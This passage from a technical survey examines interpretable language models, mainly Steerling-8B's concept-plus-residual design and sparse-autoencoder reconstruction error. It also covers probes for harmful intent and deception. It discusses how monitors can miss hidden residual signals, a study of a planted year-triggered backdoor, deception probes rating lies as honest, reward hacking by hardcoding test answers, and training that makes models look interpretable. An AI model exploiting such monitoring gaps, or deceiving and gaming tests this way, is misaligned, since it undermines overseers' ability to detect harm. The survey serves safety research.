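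Rounding each score to yes or no is more effective. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding cut accuracy to near chance on tasks where the concepts were uninformative by design. Rounding is only a partial fix, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe much of an image. It can also make a model less useful. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with yes-or-no concepts started out far less accurate than models with a penalty on excess information, and improved more slowly when people corrected only a few concepts.

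Leakage can be avoided. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model with shuffled concepts, which should reduce its accuracy to chance if its predictions depend on what the concepts mean. The paper's proposed model passed this test.

A side channel makes leakage harder to detect. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow, and point out that this test fails when a side channel can legitimately provide the extra accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats the side channel as another route for leakage, since it can carry information about the concepts as well as the task. If the concept scores leak, some unnamed information remains in the model even when the side channel is switched off.

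### Isolation and consistency

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set out two conditions for adding a residual without damaging the readable part. Take the additive model

$$f(x) = g(c(x)) + r(x),$$

where $c(x)$ are the concept scores. Isolation requires that the residual have no influence on how $g$ learns. Switching off the residual after training must return exactly the concept model that training without a residual would have produced.

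Joint training violates this. With squared error, the signal that adjusts $g$ is proportional to $g + r - y$, which vanishes once $r$ has made up the difference. Barbiero and colleagues instead use two losses:

$$\mathcal L\bigl(g(c(x)),\,y\bigr) \quad\text{for } g, \qquad \mathcal L\bigl(\mathrm{sg}[g(c(x))] + r(x),\,y\bigr) \quad\text{for } r.$$

The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, passes on the value of $g$ but treats it as a constant when gradients are computed. The training signal for $g$ is now proportional to $g - y$, regardless of $r$. In the lender example, the network still learns faster at first, but the card keeps learning until it reaches −40 points, and the network's share then shrinks to zero.

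The post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues isolates the two parts more simply, by freezing the formula before fitting the residual. The condition must cover everything that feeds into $g$. If the residual's loss also adjusts the network that produces the concept scores, the two parts are no longer isolated.

Isolation doesn't guarantee that every readable effect ends up in $g$. The post-hoc model fits its formula with an almost entirely L1 penalty, which can shrink a concept's weight and leave the rest of the concept's effect to the residual, as in the staged procedure described earlier. Some of the dog's influence could have survived the edit this way.

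Consistency requires that editing a concept's value while leaving the input alone changes the full model's output by exactly as much as it changes $g$. Equivalently, the residual's contribution must stay the same. If the lender overwrites "no missed payments" with "one missed payment" on the card, the total must fall by 40 points with or without the network.

The additive model meets this condition because $r$ depends only on $x$, which the edit doesn't change. Barbiero and colleagues classify the post-hoc model as not accounting for consistency, but their equation implies that it also meets this condition. The condition can fail when the residual also takes the concept scores as input, or when a neural network combines the two parts.

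Consistency is easy to overinterpret. It describes what happens when someone edits the card, but an applicant actually missing a payment would also change the application file, which could change $r$. It also applies to raw scores (logits), not final decisions. Suppose an edit lowers the logit by 0.5. If $g$ starts at 0 and there is no residual, the predicted probability drops from 50% to 38%. If a residual adds 10, the probability stays above 99.99%.

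The researchers tested these ideas on small language models with 623 concepts, trained on simple children's stories. An unconstrained residual cut the average effect of concept edits to about a third of its size in a concept-only model. With a residual designed for isolation and consistency, the effect was about twice as large as with the unconstrained one, and it was the same whether the residual was on or off. Isolation is built into that model, but consistency is only encouraged through the loss. The larger Steerling-8B relies on its loss for both. In the paper's controlled tests of related constraints, those enforced through the loss held only approximately and only on the training distribution.

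### Do accuracy and interpretability coexist?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Part of this is easy to prove for the additive model. If we train $g$ alone, choose any function $F$, and set $r = F - g$, the full model computes $F$ exactly. Switching off $r$ returns $g$, and editing a concept changes only $g$'s contribution, so both properties hold.

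But the two conditions don't limit what the residual computes from the input, so $F$ can be any function, including an unsafe one. The scorecard with the employer-code bonus meets both conditions and still approves some bankrupt applicants. If a harmful pattern helps fit the training data and the concepts can't express it, the stop-gradient loss will train the residual to compute it.

The claim also conflicts with one of the paper's premises, that fixing the concepts should fix the output. In its example, an image's background should not change a prediction based on size and roundness. With the residual switched on, the background can change it. The premise holds for $g$, but the accuracy is that of $g + r$.

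Their language models fit this reading. The concept-only model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, meaning that it typically gave the correct next token less than a tenth of the probability. Adding a residual closed most of that gap but not all of it, although according to the abstract, the interpretable models match ordinary ones. With its residual off, the isolated model was roughly as bad as the concept-only one, so most of the improvement came from the residual, which nobody can read. The isolated model also had 6.0 million parameters to the ordinary model's 4.2 million, so the two aren't quite comparable.

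A cap on the residual would provide the missing limit, and isolation would make the cap easier to use. The lender could retrain the network without changing the card, so the safety margin calculated from the card would remain valid.

For a language model, however, the cap would have to be fairly loose. If the residual can move each token's logit by at most $c$ in either direction, it can multiply any token's probability by at most $e^{2c}$. Closing a tenfold gap in perplexity therefore requires $c$ to be at least 1.15. With $c$ at 1.15, the residual could also make a rare harmful token almost ten times as likely, and a harmful phrase of ten such tokens almost ten billion times as likely.

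## A released language model with a declared residual: Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that computes an explicit residual for every token it generates. It resembles the concept models with a side channel, but on a much larger scale, with 33,732 named concepts and 1.35 trillion tokens of training text. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, according to the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. LLaMA2 7B, an older open model of similar size, averages 48.2%, and OLMo 2 7B averages 67.3%.

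Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. At each masked position, a 32-layer transformer produces a final activation vector $h$ with 4,096 entries. An ordinary model would pass $h$ straight to its output layer, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts and passes on their sum:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

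The first part, $\hat k$, comes from the named concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, and a small network computes its activation, between 0 and 1, from $h$. The model multiplies the vectors of the 32 most active concepts by their activations and adds the results. The second part, $\hat u$, comes in the same way from the 128 most active of 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains.

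Because the output layer is linear, the logit of any token $y$ splits too:

$$\ell_y = \hat k^\top W_y + \hat u^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y,$$

where $W_y$ holds the output layer's weights for $y$. A reviewer can therefore see exactly how much each concept added to the logit.

To build its list of named concepts, Guide Labs had another language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts such as "Risk and Danger", and trained a classifier to label the rest of the training text. The company then showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. People found a recognizable idea in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. The discovered concepts have no names until someone studies them.

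### The parts always add up to the original vector

Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the sum gives $\bar h = h$, so with the residual switched on, Steerling-8B computes exactly what its transformer and output layer would compute without a concept layer. Because the split only labels the computation, the model can represent any unsafe behavior that the same transformer could represent without the split.

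The identity would also hold if all the concept vectors were random, because the residual would make up the difference. The same is true of an SAE's reconstruction plus its error. Guide Labs describes its attribution as exact, but this refers to the arithmetic of the last step. It doesn't explain how the 32 transformer layers computed $h$, and Guide Labs says it doesn't claim the whole model is understandable.

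*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that passes only $\hat k + \hat u$ to the output layer, with no residual. Even that design would have been only partly readable, since $\hat u$ consists of unnamed concepts.

The released model needs a residual partly because Guide Labs saved memory by building the vectors of all 101,196 discovered concepts from the same 256 basis vectors. As a result, $\hat u$ can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the residual has to hold anything outside them that 32 named concepts can't express. In a small-scale test, this compression raised the residual's share of the logits from about 10% to about 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

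### Four losses and a dropout rate

Since the architecture doesn't force the model to use its concepts, the training has to encourage it. The main stage of training combines four losses:

- The language-modeling loss rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens.
- The concept loss trains the activations of the named concepts to match the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$, the probability that at least one token $t$ expresses concept $c$.
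- The reconstruction loss trains $\hat u$ to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the concepts that the labels say are present.
- The independence loss penalizes covariance between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$.

If the named activations matched the labels and the reconstruction were perfect, the residual would be zero. But the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the network that produces the discovered concepts, so they don't train the transformer to produce vectors that the concepts can express.

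Training also applied dropout to the residual, randomly setting part of it to zero. The rate was 10% in pretraining, the main stage, and 30% in mid-training, a shorter second stage. Dropout is off when the model is in use. Neither dropout nor any of the losses sets a maximum for the residual on a given input.

During pretraining, the independence loss didn't cover the residual. Mid-training added a second term that penalizes covariance between $\varepsilon$ and the named concepts, but no term penalizes covariance between $\varepsilon$ and the discovered concepts. Guide Labs chose a linear penalty because the output layer is linear. If $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ have zero covariance, their contributions to every logit are uncorrelated, which makes it easier to say how much each contributes. But this penalty, like other linear penalties, could leave information about a violation in a nonlinear form.

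The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to the training schedule, which by then masked most of the text and made the model rely more on its own predicted concepts and less on the correct labels it had received earlier. The company had not seen this effect in its small-scale tests. Mid-training reduced the loss from 1.907 to 1.546, still well above its level for most of pretraining.

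A loss of 1.546 is hard to translate into an amount of overlap because the loss is based on covariance rather than correlation. Doubling the length of both vectors would multiply the loss by 16 without changing how well either vector predicts the other. Some of the late rise could therefore come from longer concept vectors. If the overlap is real, though, it weakens control through named concepts. A reviewer who sets a weapons concept to zero may leave some of the same information active in the discovered concepts.

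### What a concept share of 0.876 can hide

Guide Labs measures how much the concepts matter with

$$\frac{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y|}{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|},$$

averaged over predictions on held-out text. This share rose from 0.851 after pretraining to 0.876 after mid-training. By extrapolating from smaller models, the company had predicted 0.919, so the residual's share was about one and a half times what it expected (12.4% instead of 8.1%). The share does rise with scale, but the fitted curve doesn't settle whether the residual eventually disappears. The 90% interval for the share's upper limit runs from 0.856 to 1.

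The share of 0.876 includes discovered concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't mean that people can read 87.6% of each prediction. The share also uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the named concepts add 10 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 20/21, or 95%, even though the logit of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

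Even without any cancellation, a small residual can decide which token wins. Suppose the model is choosing between tokens A and B:

| | Token A | Token B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Residual | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Logit | 4.7 | 5.1 | +0.4 |
| Concepts' share of absolute size | 94.3% | 94.1% | 25% |

The concepts alone favor A, but adding the residual makes B more likely. If these are the only two plausible tokens, B's probability rises from 45% to 60%. The concepts account for about 94% of each logit, but most of that is the same for both tokens and so doesn't affect the output. The output depends only on the differences between logits, and here the residual contributes three quarters of the difference, counting contributions by absolute size. If A begins a refusal and B begins dangerous instructions, the concepts' average share doesn't show that the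 residual has made the dangerous output more likely.

Even with a mean share of 12.4%, the residual could also account for half or more of the absolute logit size in up to a quarter of predictions.

A declared residual makes it possible to run a version of Debot and Marra's side-channel test on every token, by checking whether the top choice changes without $\varepsilon$. This takes little extra computation because the concept layer sits just before the output layer. A log of these checks would flag the choice of B above, but it would miss a harmful choice that the named or discovered concepts produced on their own.

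### Training without a residual, and dropping it afterwards

To find out whether the model needs the residual, Guide Labs trained two versions of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, one with a residual and one without. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage from four options, accuracy was about 0.36 with the residual and 0.31 without it. Guessing gives 0.25, so the version without a residual lost nearly half of the improvement over chance. Removing the residual made the concept share 1 by construction, but Guide Labs decided that this wasn't worth the loss of capability and kept the residual.

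This result is worse than the one Ismail and colleagues reported for the design without a residual, where models with concepts scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on five benchmarks. Compressing the discovered concepts might explain some of the difference.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model seems to depend much less on its residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two experiments test different things. A model trained with a residual and dropout may learn to rely mostly on the concepts, whereas one trained without a residual may learn less. The models also differ greatly in size and amount of training.

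Removing the residual from the finished model is closer to the test a safety auditor needs, but ordinary benchmarks would still miss any effects of the residual that appear only on rare inputs.

### An outside analysis of the named concepts

Barbiero and colleagues tested which concepts the released model's predictions depend on. They calculated how $\bar h$ changes when the input changes slightly, and how much of that change lies along directions that the named concepts also respond to. Their score is 0 if all of the change lies along those directions and 1 if none does. When they included only the most active named concepts, the score fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the named ones. They conclude that the predictions depend almost entirely on those 500.

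For comparison, Barbiero and colleagues tested how much the answers of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, depend on its written reasoning. The score was above 0.8, so on this measure Steerling-8B's concepts are much more closely tied to its predictions than Qwen2.5's written reasoning is to its answers. But they acknowledge that 500 concepts per prediction are too many for a person to review.

The analysis excludes the discovered concepts and doesn't test the residual separately. The score also can't show that an output passes through the concepts, because it compares directions and ignores how much each concept contributes. Suppose a model's vector $h$ has two entries, and a different named concept responds to each. If both concept vectors are zero, the concepts contribute nothing and the residual produces the whole output. The score is still a perfect 0, because every change in $h$ changes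 the response of at least one concept.

In a second test, they kept only the 16 most active concepts, and the score dropped to zero once all 16 were included. One would expect this with the residual switched off, because with it on, $\bar h$ would normally still respond to changes that the 16 concepts miss. The restriction also made the model's predictions worse.

Barbiero and colleagues also included a model of this type in their comparison of small language models, described in the previous section. Changing its concepts affected the next token less, on average, than changing those of the other three concept-based models. But suppressing a group of concepts almost eliminated the tokens associated with that group. The comparison with the other models isn't quite fair, because they changed those models' concept activations directly but added concept vectors to the early layers of this model's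 transformer.

### Does suppressing a concept identify the cause?

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows how someone might use the concepts to make Steerling-8B safer. The company finds which concepts were active when the model produced a harmful answer. It then suppresses those concepts, or copies in the concept activations that go with the sentence "I cannot help with that." On prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous topics, the two techniques together cut the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The company reports that this beats fine-tuning a LLaMA model of the same size on 10,000 corrective examples.

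That is a large improvement for a method that needs no retraining, but the model still gives harmful answers to more than a quarter of the prompts. The demonstration doesn't examine the residual, so the remaining failures could come from the residual, from discovered concepts or from suppression that was too weak. Repeating the test with the residual switched off would help separate these explanations. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method and has focused on safety more than on general capability. Copying in a refusal could make the model refuse almost any prompt, so a full evaluation would also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

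A successful suppression isn't proof that the suppressed concept caused the harmful answer. In the method that the technical report describes, the model lowers the logit of every token $v$ by

$$s \cdot \max(0,\, e_c^\top W_v),$$

where $e_c$ is the concept's direction and $s$ is the strength of the suppression. This penalizes words associated with the concept, whichever part of the sum made them likely. If the residual had raised the logit of "detonator", suppressing an explosives concept would still lower it. That makes suppression more useful as a safeguard and less useful as a diagnosis.

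Editing a concept's activation directly can also leave the output unchanged. If a reviewer sets an activation to zero and the model then recomputes $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, the residual grows by exactly what the concept lost. This would violate the consistency condition from the previous section.

Guide Labs avoids this by adding the concept's direction to the activation vectors in earlier layers, which changes $h$ itself. After pretraining, this method failed, at any strength, to activate about a third of the tested concepts. The company then trained the model to respond to such additions, and its steering scores improved. The model therefore needed training, as well as a concept layer, to be controlled through its concepts.

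A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more general objection that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labeled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to monitor it. Such training can teach a model to produce reassuring signals without changing its behavior. The post asks interpretability researchers for their views, but no reply appears with it.

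The claim of no causal effect is probably too strong for this model, since the concept terms are part of the sum that produces each logit and the model works fairly well without its residual. The objection is more convincing about what the labels mean. Guide Labs says its concepts mostly describe the topics of passages in the training text. Suppose the model is writing a login page and could produce either a secure line of code or one with a subtle flaw. Concepts for web programming and passwords would be active either way, and their names would be accurate. Which line the model writes could still depend on a difference of a few tenths in the logits, as it did with tokens A and B.

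## What the unexplained part of language models contains

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to send most of its output through concepts. Most language models aren't trained this way, and their residual is usually the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), $h - \hat h$. Researchers can study this error without changing the model, by testing what predicts it and what a classifier can decode from it.

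### Error that a linear formula can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for 329 published SAEs, trained on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text and looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the SAE's error from the activation vector itself:

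$$h - \hat h = Bh + n.$$

They call $Bh$ the linear error and the remainder, $n$, the nonlinear error. On vectors not used to fit $B$, the linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the total error's variance, depending on the SAE, which they summarize as "about half".

Missing features would produce linear error. If the model has a direction for some concept but the SAE has no feature for it, the concept's whole contribution ends up in the error. As long as that direction is roughly perpendicular to the others, a linear map can estimate the concept's activation from $h$ and reproduce its contribution.

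Shrinkage would also produce linear error, but uniform shrinkage isn't the main explanation here. The reconstructions in this study were about 10% too short. If the SAE had returned 90% of every activation vector, the error would be $0.1h$, and $Bh$ would point in the same direction as $h$, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. An SAE that shrinks some features much more than others could still give a cosine of 0.5, and its error would contain weaker copies of features that people have already named.

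The size of the error is even easier to predict than its direction. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ explained 86% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. It may seem odd that a linear formula can predict a square, but it follows if the error is a sum of missing features. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular directions $y_i$, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. Its activation $w_i$ is then 0 or $s_i$, so $w_i^2 = s_iw_i$, and

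$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i s_i w_i,$$

which is linear in the activations. Real features vary in strength, so the real fit is only approximate. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict, which suggests that missing features make up less of it.

### A floor that larger SAEs don't remove

Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes, from about 16,000 features to about a million. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active per token, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) closely follows

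$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of features. The nonlinear error stays at about 0.122 whatever the size. They attribute the part that shrinks as $W$ grows to absent features, meaning features that a larger SAE would learn. Putting these numbers together gives this breakdown:

| Number of features | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
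|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

In the top row, a large enough SAE would remove 40% of the error. The outlook is worse in the third row, at a million features, where a large enough SAE would remove only about 15% of the error and 56% is nonlinear. Progress is also slow, since halving the absent-feature term takes about nine times as many features.

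The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation from one layer at one level of sparsity. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs grew. It also falls when an SAE can use more features per token, although a reviewer then has more to read. But a floor has turned up elsewhere too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a curve for GPT-4 with a constant term of 0.09:

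$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

Here $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If the curve held up to $C = 1$, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still leave about 15% unexplained.

The "absent features" column is probably the least reassuring for safety, even though its values shrink. It measures variance, and rare features contribute almost none. A million-feature SAE could lack thousands of features that each fire on one token in a million, and the fitted curve would look the same.

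### What the nonlinear error might be

Engels and colleagues suggest three sources for an SAE's error. The SAE may not have learned some of the model's features, and the model may have a dense component that no short list of features can describe. The SAE may also introduce error by reconstructing the features it has learned with slightly wrong directions or strengths. They suspect that this introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear part of the error.

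If this is right, much of the nonlinear error arises because the SAE inaccurately represents features already in its dictionary, not because part of the model is hidden.

To test their method, they needed activations whose true features they knew. They took an SAE's reconstructions and ran them through the SAE again as if they were real activations. They added random noise either to the input, to imitate a dense component, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two components correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The method didn't work as expected on artificial activations built from random directions, so its estimates depend on real activations having the right kind of structure.

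Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of it unexplained, and the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59%. Another language model predicted from a description when each feature would fire, and it did about five percentage points better on the features from the linear part. Engels and colleagues take this as evidence that the two parts differ in kind. The differences are in the direction they predicted, but small. The SAE for the nonlinear part also explained 41% of it, which is a fair amount of sparse structure for something that supposedly contains few features.

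Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error have had limited success. A slower and more careful method for choosing which features to activate reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The SAE outputs of earlier components of the model predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. So the pessimistic reading is fairly well supported for current SAEs. The size of the persistent part doesn't show whether it contains anything that matters for safety.

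### Finding missing features by looking in the right place

On the optimistic reading, an SAE leaves out features because it has limited room, so training it on a narrower range of text should bring some of them back. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. They compared these SAEs with the general-purpose ones that Engels and colleagues had studied.

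The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than the general SAE, and less of their remaining error was linear. Their features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while the general SAE's features that were active on medical text included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". We would expect these results if the general SAE's linear error had contained medical concepts. They don't establish O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires, because the nonlinear error remained and variance explained is weak evidence about rare features within medicine.

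Others had also found two gaps in general SAEs. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. And SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text did not find features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Refusal is common in chat models, so an SAE can miss even a common safety-relevant feature because its training text contained few examples of it.

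*Decoding Dark Matter* goes after rare concepts more directly. Its method retrieves text related to a chosen subject and trains an SAE on that text with a "tilted" loss. An ordinary loss is an average over examples, whereas a tilted loss is

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\,\cdot\,\text{loss}}\bigr],$$

which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on nearly every example and 10 on one in a million. The average is 0.10001, so training has almost no reason to fix the bad example. With $t = 2$, the tilted loss is about 3.1, and almost all of it comes from that one example. The resulting SAEs captured rare concepts in their subject better than general ones did, and the tilted loss made their features easier to interpret.

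Researchers who suspect that fine-tuning has added a harmful behavior can also narrow the search by training an SAE on the differences between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a language model with 360 million parameters and a planted backdoor that made it write database code open to attack when the prompt mentioned the year 2024, but safe code when it mentioned 2023. The SAE isolated the backdoor better than a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models together. Subtracting the original model's activations removes nearly everything that fine-tuning left unchanged, so the SAE no longer has to represent millions of ordinary concepts alongside the backdoor.

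All of these methods need a hint about where to look. An auditor who suspects medical misuse can train a medical SAE, and one who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two models. If nobody suspects a trigger and it never appears in the SAE's training text, even a tilted loss has no examples of it to weight more heavily.

### Traces of fine-tuning data in the error

Some evidence comes from decoding the error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether activations reveal that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. It splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, and trains one detector on each part.

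In the Pythia language models, detection worked less well on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of what was lost. The error gave better detection than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, across six architecture families. Simple explanations such as text length, vocabulary or activation size didn't account for the pattern.

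They also repeated the test with shuffled labels, an important check for this kind of probe. An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, and a linear classifier with that many weights can perfectly fit almost any labeling of 4,000 examples, including a random one. To show that the error contains real information, the classifier must therefore label new examples more accurately than one trained on shuffled labels.

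Having seen a document before plausibly shifts the model's activations slightly along many directions, and an SAE that keeps only the few dozen strongest features would drop most of those small shifts. If so, the error could also contain other effects of fine-tuning, including a tendency to behave differently in some narrow situation. The study tested only membership, but it seems right to conclude that suppressing SAE features may not protect privacy, because the error can still reveal what the model was trained on.

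An SAE can learn a concept but reconstruct it too weakly, so finding information in the error doesn't show that the reconstruction lacks it. It is more useful to compare a probe on the reconstruction with a probe on the full activation, which is the reconstruction plus the error. If the second probe does better, the improvement comes from adding the error back.

### Probes for harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made this comparison for a safety task. They trained linear probes to detect whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent, and they labeled harmful prompts as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeded. To make the task harder, they disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, such as by asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. For the final test, they used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises from those in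 training.

The table shows how well each probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, measured by AUC:

| What the probe reads | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, general SAE | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Reconstruction, SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.998 | 0.960 |

On familiar prompts, the error adds almost nothing to a probe's accuracy. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the general SAE's reconstruction ranks about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for a probe on the full activation. An auditor who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE keeps everything relevant to harmful intent.

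Smith and colleagues lean toward the obvious explanation, that the SAE discards part of the information that identifies harmful intent across different kinds of prompt. But the results could also occur if the reconstruction kept all the necessary information and the probe, trained on familiar prompts, learned a shortcut that failed on unfamiliar ones. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help decide between the two explanations.

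Probes that used individual SAE features did worse than probes on full activations. A single feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they transferred less well to unfamiliar prompts than full activations did, although the team had expected readable features to transfer better. The model may have no compact concept of harmful intent, or the SAE may be missing some of the relevant features. After these and similar results from other groups, the team gave SAE research lower priority.

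The readable features did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because a question-mark feature separated the harmless prompts from the others so well. They then corrected the data for every probe, so the probe on full activations also benefited from the SAE.

### Later comparisons, including deception

Other comparisons also mostly show that SAE features add little to a probe's accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that they sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of standard probes gave no consistent improvement. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness on such tasks. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe for sycophancy (telling users what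 they want to hear) was less accurate on SAE features than on raw activations, although the SAE probe had only a few large weights, which made it much easier to interpret. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most evaluations use clean labels and test data close to the training data, which could understate the value of SAE features in practice. That objection doesn't fit the DeepMind test well, because the SAE features in that test fell behind most clearly on unfamiliar data.

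*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that probes on SAE features and probes on raw activations from Gemma 2 27B performed similarly at detecting deception. The SAE may lose nothing important, or the probes may have worked too badly for any loss to show. In the same paper, logistic-regression probes on raw activations from another model, Mistral Small, had an average AUC of 0.47 on new kinds of lie, where guessing gives 0.5. On cases where a model denied having dangerous knowledge, the AUC was about 0.14, so the probes usually rated the lies as more honest than the truth.

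Mistral's activations still contained the information. After asking the model whether its last answer had been deceptive, the researchers trained new probes on each kind of lie separately, and the average AUC rose to 0.93. Similarly, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on raw activations with matching data reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. So when a deception probe finds nothing in an SAE's error, the reason could easily be that it was trained on the wrong examples.

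One more result measures the error's share of a probe's output directly. A linear probe's weighted sum splits exactly into two parts:

$$w^\top h = w^\top\hat h + w^\top(h - \hat h).$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* measures how much of a probe's margin comes from an SAE's reconstruction and how much comes from its error. The probe, trained on Qwen3-8B, detects when the model cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests in its code. The reconstruction contributed 26% of the margin and the error contributed 74%, so a reviewer who studied only the SAE's features would miss most of this probe's signal.

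The exact percentages may depend on the choice of probe. In the same paper, a logistic-regression probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B kept a training accuracy of at least 98% across several strengths of regularization, which discourages large weights. But the features it relied on changed almost completely, and only 7% of the features on either top-30 list at the two extreme settings were on both. Many directions can separate the same two groups, and some may overlap with the SAE's error much more than others. As with any probe, the split describes the information the classifier uses, which may not be what the model uses.

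### Larger errors on unfamiliar inputs

All the FVU figures above come from ordinary text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, studied how SAEs behave when the input changes. They trained a small 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, trained SAEs on its activations, and then fed the model stories with typos.

The typos activated more SAE features, nearly 30% more when every word contained one, and they often increased the reconstruction error as well. The researchers combine the two effects in a single score:

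$$\frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the typical squared error on the training data, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature fires in training, so rare features count for more. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7, or about 8%. The combined score doesn't show how much of the increase came from the error.

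They also tested 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Successful jailbreaks activated more features than failed ones at the last token of the prompt. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in failed ones. Some of that gap is expected because the researchers chose these features for their correlation with success. The gap is also in the readable part of the model, so it isn't direct evidence that jailbreaks leave a larger residual.

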